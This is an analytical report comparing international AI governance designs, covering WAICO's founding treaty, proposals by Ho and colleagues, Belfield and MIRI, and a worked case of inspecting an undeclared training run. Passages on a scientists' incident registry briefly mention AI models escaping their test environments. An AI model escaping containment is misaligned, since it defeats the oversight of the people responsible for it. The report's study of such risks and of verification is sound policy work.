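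The coffee agreement also shows the danger of limits that have to be renegotiated. In 1989 the members could not agree on new quotas, so they suspended quotas altogether, and prices fell sharply. The International Coffee Organization still exists but no longer sets quotas. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension. The two governments agreed to extend it two days before it would have expired, and it ended in February 2026 with no successor.

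An approaching end date also weakens the threat of retaliation. In the tariff model of Downs and his colleagues, the threat to end a deal with no end date can deter a country from cheating even when it would gain up to 19 times what it would lose each year without the deal. That limit falls to 4.3 times the yearly loss when the deal has five years left, and to 0.95 times when it has one year left, unless both sides expect to renew.

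An end date matters less for an AI agreement if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. In the simplified calculation based on RAND's model, a five-year end date lowers the largest gain that the threat of retaliation can deter by about 30% if the chance of AGI is 2% a month. If the chance is 20% a month, the end date makes almost no difference, because AGI would probably end retaliation long before the agreement ran out.

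Permanence also has benefits that these calculations omit. Experienced inspectors notice when this year's figures do not fit those from five years ago, but good staff avoid a body that may close. A company can also delay its answers until a temporary body's mandate runs out. A fixed term, however, gives weaker members leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, partly because countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently before seeing how the treaty worked. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and many non-nuclear states have since complained that they gave up their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

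### A lasting body with short-lived limits

Founders can give different parts of the agreement different lifespans. The inspectorate, its records and the duty to admit inspectors could have no end date, while the limits on training could expire every year or two. The staff would keep their expertise, and no government would be stuck for long with a limit based on outdated models. Letting the limits expire goes further than updating a threshold, because members would also have to decide whether they still wanted a limit at all.

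The treaty then has to settle what happens if they cannot agree. If the limit lapses, any government that wants to train without one has a reason to block the talks. If the old limit continues, a deadlock hurts those who want stricter rules, since better methods let developers do more with the same compute. Keeping the old limit is less dangerous, because inspectors would still have a rule to enforce. The IEA's founders chose the same default for their whole treaty, which would continue after its first ten years unless a majority of the board voted to end it.

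An AI body could start cautiously with temporary mandates, as the FATF did. The FATF worked under temporary mandates for 30 years before its members made it permanent in 2019, and its grey list gave them a good reason to keep renewing it. An AI body that started with incident reports and joint tests could win support in the same way, but a powerful member could use each early renewal to demand weaker inspections. Founders could reduce that risk by holding each renewal vote at least a year before the mandate ended and letting a majority decide.

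Fixed dates are also a poor guide to when AI rules need review. Members could agree to meet within 60 days if a model crossed a danger threshold in the body's tests, or if a third of them asked. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing a body's meetings and activities with its past record to tell a temporary lull from real decline. Reviewers of an AI inspectorate would also need to estimate the share of frontier training its rules still covered, because it could visit more data centres every year while developers moved their most advanced work outside those rules.

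## Existing and proposed AI bodies compared

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. The founders settled its legal form, voting rule, dues and exit clause, but did not give it the task of checking training runs. Researchers who propose bodies for frontier AI tend to start with such checks and leave more of the institution's design undecided.

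### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025, and the first members signed less than a year later. The IAEA's founders took much longer to agree on a text, but China's partners gave up very little by signing.

Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the first signatories, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and others. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By August WAICO had 37 members, with nearly half of the world's land and people, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.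 SESEC adds that most members have limited technological capabilities. China is the only member with a large share of frontier compute. Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the September Call, so these governments evidently do not think they have to choose between the two.

The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to approve the agreement and that 38 countries were now founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti.ru reported. That makes two of the three required ratifications. The Russian site Klerk.ru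 gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. Its aims are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries' access, and deal jointly with AI's risks. To achieve them, WAICO is supposed to:

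- match members that need AI products and services with members that can supply them;
- help members build up their skills and institutions;
- align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source software;
- promote global governance of AI and work with the UN and other organisations.

All of this covers civilian AI only. Nothing on the list involves monitoring a training run, counting chips or visiting a data centre.

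WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can decide only if two thirds of the members attend. It seeks consensus, but if every effort fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. With the original 29 members, at least 20 must attend, and if only 20 attend and all vote, 14 votes pass a decision. With 38 members, the figures are 26 and 18. A minority of members could therefore decide for the whole membership, and China could not block a decision alone.

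Magliveras is more worried about the early months. If WAICO starts with three members, two make a quorum, and he warns that one vote in favour could be enough. That would happen only if the other state abstained, since two thirds of two votes means both. But he is right that two states could briefly run a body designed for dozens, and that nobody knows when the rest will ratify.

WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which sorts countries into ten broad classes plus one for the least developed. The choice looks odd, and Magliveras cannot explain it, but it may spread the cost. If members paid in proportion to their UN dues, China would owe roughly three quarters of the total, and broad classes would probably reduce that share. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from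 governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's purposes. These rules protect WAICO only if members are willing to refuse the money, which is hardest when dues are late and the donor is a company from the host country.

Leaving is simple. A member gives written notice at least a year ahead and still has to pay what it owes.

Judging by Magliveras's account of the agreement, WAICO seems unlikely to produce legally binding principles and guidelines on AI without another treaty, though he thinks it might. An international organisation has only the powers that its members give it, expressly or by clear implication, and WAICO's members asked it to "align", "coordinate", "promote" and "share". Its Council can bind them on dues and admissions, but it would need a clearer grant of power to bind them on how companies train models.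 Each member would still need a national law to bind its companies.

WAICO's standards could spread without being binding. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. A government that trains its officials and buys AI systems through WAICO would find it convenient to adopt the standards those systems already meet. SESEC leaves open whether this will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese-led standards in practice.

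### What researchers have proposed

Lewis Ho and colleagues wrote the best-known early outline, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Duncan Snidal, one of the political scientists behind the scales of obligation, precision and delegation. They began with the jobs that need doing internationally and sorted them into four possible institutions:

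- A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to establish an agreed view of the opportunities and risks.
- An **Advanced AI Governance Organisation** would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A **Frontier AI Collaborative**, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop advanced models and widen access to them.
- An **AI Safety Project** would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models, much as the CERN laboratory gives physicists a shared accelerator.

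The UN's scientific panel now does roughly the work of the Commission, and WAICO has taken on some of the Collaborative's task of widening access. Nobody has set up the Governance Organisation. Ho and his co-authors described monitoring as ranging from self-reporting to on-site inspections, but did not specify how far an organisation should go. They also left its voting rules, dues and exit terms open, because they were comparing functions rather than drafting a statute.

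Haydn Belfield proposes several institutions linked by the supply of chips. Each country would first regulate frontier training at home, using compute thresholds to decide which developers need risk assessments and approval. Belfield expects these thresholds to rise over time. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems and certify the adequate ones. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. This resembles jurisdictional certification, with the penalty concentrated on one product. Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models themselves.

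Mark Robinson's 2025 proposal called for an international AI agency to be in place by 2028. The IAEA took only a little longer to set up, but its comprehensive safeguards came many years later, so an AI agency that opened in 2028 might not gain the right to enter data centres until long afterwards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in 2025 that would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The United States and China would lead a coalition of parties to the treaty. The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach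 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster could not easily break the limit.

That margin shrinks as training methods improve. MIRI's draft would therefore also ban some research, including work on more efficient methods that bring superintelligence closer and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. No other proposal here tries to keep its threshold effective for longer in this way. The research ban is also the most intrusive part of the draft, because inspectors would have to track what researchers are working on as well as what their machines are doing.

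The exit terms are equally strict. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, on the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders, would give the treaty unlimited duration. A state could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, wording taken from the NPT, but it would have to give 12 months' notice rather than the NPT's three. During that year it would have to help the treaty's agency certify that it could not develop or deploy dangerous AI after leaving. If it refused to cooperate, the other parties could take protective actions under the treaty, ranging from sanctions to sabotage and military force against AI facilities.

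The containment standards and incident registry that about 400 scientists requested in October 2026 would be much narrower. Both concern what a model can do and whether it escapes, so a developer could fully follow the standards without telling anyone how much compute it had used.

| Body | Legal force | What is counted | Who may inspect | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Treaty, but probably no power to bind members on AI training | Nothing related to training | Nobody | A year's notice, with debts still due |
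| Governance Organisation (Lewis Ho and colleagues) | Standards, with their legal status left open | Large training runs or computing resources, as options | Possibly the organisation | Not stated |
| International AI Agency with chips agreement (Belfield) | National laws, backed by an agreement on chip exports | Training compute and advanced chips | The agency, which monitors national systems | A state without certification cannot import advanced chips |
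| Draft treaty (MIRI) | Binding ban | Training compute, chips and some research | The treaty's agency | A year's notice and proof that it cannot build dangerous AI |

The gaps follow from who wrote each text. Diplomats had to agree on WAICO's votes and dues before anyone would sign, and could leave out inspections because no signatory insisted on them. Researchers started from the danger and worked back to what would have to be counted. The hardest bargain is over how inspections, votes and dues fit together, because a state's willingness to be inspected depends on who votes on the inspection and who pays the inspectors. A government would have to settle that question before signing, though Lewis Ho and colleagues could postpone it in 2023.

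### An undeclared run under three designs

A hypothetical case shows why the missing voting rules matter. A developer secretly trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 H100s. With the same cluster and speed as in the earlier examples, the run performs about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and passes 10^26 on day 58. On day 20, analysts at an international body notice that the site draws far more power than its declared jobs need.

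Suppose the developer's country has agreed that companies should declare any run above 10^26 FLOP in advance. This is only a promise under the voluntary design but a legal duty under the other two. Under those two, the developer has been breaking the rule since the first day of its undeclared run, long before the run crosses the threshold.

The table gives every assumed delay, with the day on which each step ends in brackets.

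| Step | Voluntary reporting | Board must approve | Inspection unless the board objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check the power data | 7 days (27) | 7 days (27) | 7 days (27) |
| Staff put questions to the company or state | 30 days for a first reply (57), 30 for a second (87) | 14 days (41) | No separate delay |
| Board acts | It cannot order a visit | 14 days to call a meeting and vote (55) | 1 day to object (28) |
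| Inspectors get inside | No right of entry | 7 days (62) | 5 days (33) |
| **Inspectors inside** | **Never** | **Day 62, if enough members vote yes** | **Day 33, unless enough members vote no** |

The last column uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's time limits, rounded up to whole days. The delays in the middle column are generous guesses. In 1993 the IAEA's Board insisted on access in North Korea 47 days after the agency's first formal signal. If an AI body's board took that long after day 27, it would act on day 74, and the state could still refuse.

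With voluntary reporting, the developer could spend two months answering letters. It might reply on day 57 that the chips were serving customers, and on day 87 that its logs were confidential. The body could publish its suspicion at any time, and a company worried about its reputation might then let inspectors in. But the developer could legally refuse, and the run would finish three days after the second reply.

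If the board has to approve, inspectors enter four days after the run passes 10^26 FLOP and 28 days before it ends. They have that much time only because somebody noticed early. The procedure takes 42 days from the first suspicion, so inspectors would arrive too late if the first clue came after day 48. The other procedure takes 13 days and would still work with a clue on day 77.

Most of this difference comes from deadlines, which the founders could shorten without changing the vote. Under the nuclear test ban treaty's deadlines, for example, a request made on day 27 would bring inspectors to the border by day 33, even though a board has to approve the request.

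Whether the council votes to block an inspection or to approve one still matters when many members abstain. In the earlier example of a divided council of 41 states, inspectors would go in on day 33 under the chemical weapons rule but never under the test ban rule, however short the deadlines were.

Even on day 33, inspectors without tamper-evident records might see only 50,000 idle chips and be told that a customer has just left. But the developer would lose the use of its cluster about a third of the way through, at least while the inspectors stayed.

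The same cluster would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, before analysts could finish their first look at the power data. No inspection triggered by suspicion could be fast enough, so MIRI's draft depends on continuous monitoring of chips. WAICO would not get as far as the first letter in the voluntary column, because its functions do not include asking developers about training runs.

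### Objections and replies

A state can join WAICO and participate fully without any company changing how it trains a model. That is a serious objection to treating WAICO as the start of an inspectorate, but a weaker objection to WAICO itself. Guo described its focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, and it may do that well. Magliveras raises a more awkward point when he calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". China has only one vote, but most members will depend on China for models, training and probably money, and few have enough experts to challenge a Chinese draft standard. Wider membership would help, though Magliveras doubts that WAICO's promoters care much about attracting Western states.

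Unlike a club founded on the September Call, WAICO has a treaty ratified by one of the two leading frontier states, China. Members could in theory agree later to share incident reports or declare large training runs, but China would have little reason to accept that while the United States stayed outside.

Certification schemes such as Belfield's have a different problem with the United States. They need its help to withhold chips from other countries, so it could enforce the rules abroad while ignoring them at home. Belfield replies that these institutions could take years or decades to build, that progress would be gradual, and that governments have already taken the first steps with export controls and domestic rules. Gradual progress makes the plan more politically realistic, but by the time the agency existed, developers might be able to match today's frontier models on clusters too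 small for its controls to cover. A slow start would work only if the agency focused on each new frontier and accepted that older capabilities would spread.

Lewis Ho and colleagues acknowledged similar difficulties for their Governance Organisation. Its standards would have to keep up with fast and unpredictable progress, and leading states might need an incentive to join. They also warned that an AI Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models, and that those companies might refuse it access because of security concerns. The dispute over Britain's access to new American models has since shown that a government can refuse on a company's behalf.

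The weak point of the scientists' registry is that it depends on reports from the people with the most to lose by making them. A company whose model has escaped its test environment may face lawsuits, a fall in its share price and new regulation. To encourage reporting, American aviation usually lets pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA. An AI registry could offer the same protection, but it would have to exclude deliberate breaches, and victims such as a hacked company would still want to know who was responsible. Even if the registry never caught a dishonest developer, it would be useful for showing which containment methods keep failing.

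Critics can object that MIRI's draft would require the two most competitive AI powers to give up the technology they are competing over, and that it permits force against those who refuse. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. It argues that the plan would be technically sufficient if they carried it out now, that people could keep using today's AI, and that a worked-out text gives governments something to start from if they change their minds. Whether enforcing the treaty is worth the risk of war then depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a disaster such as human extinction.
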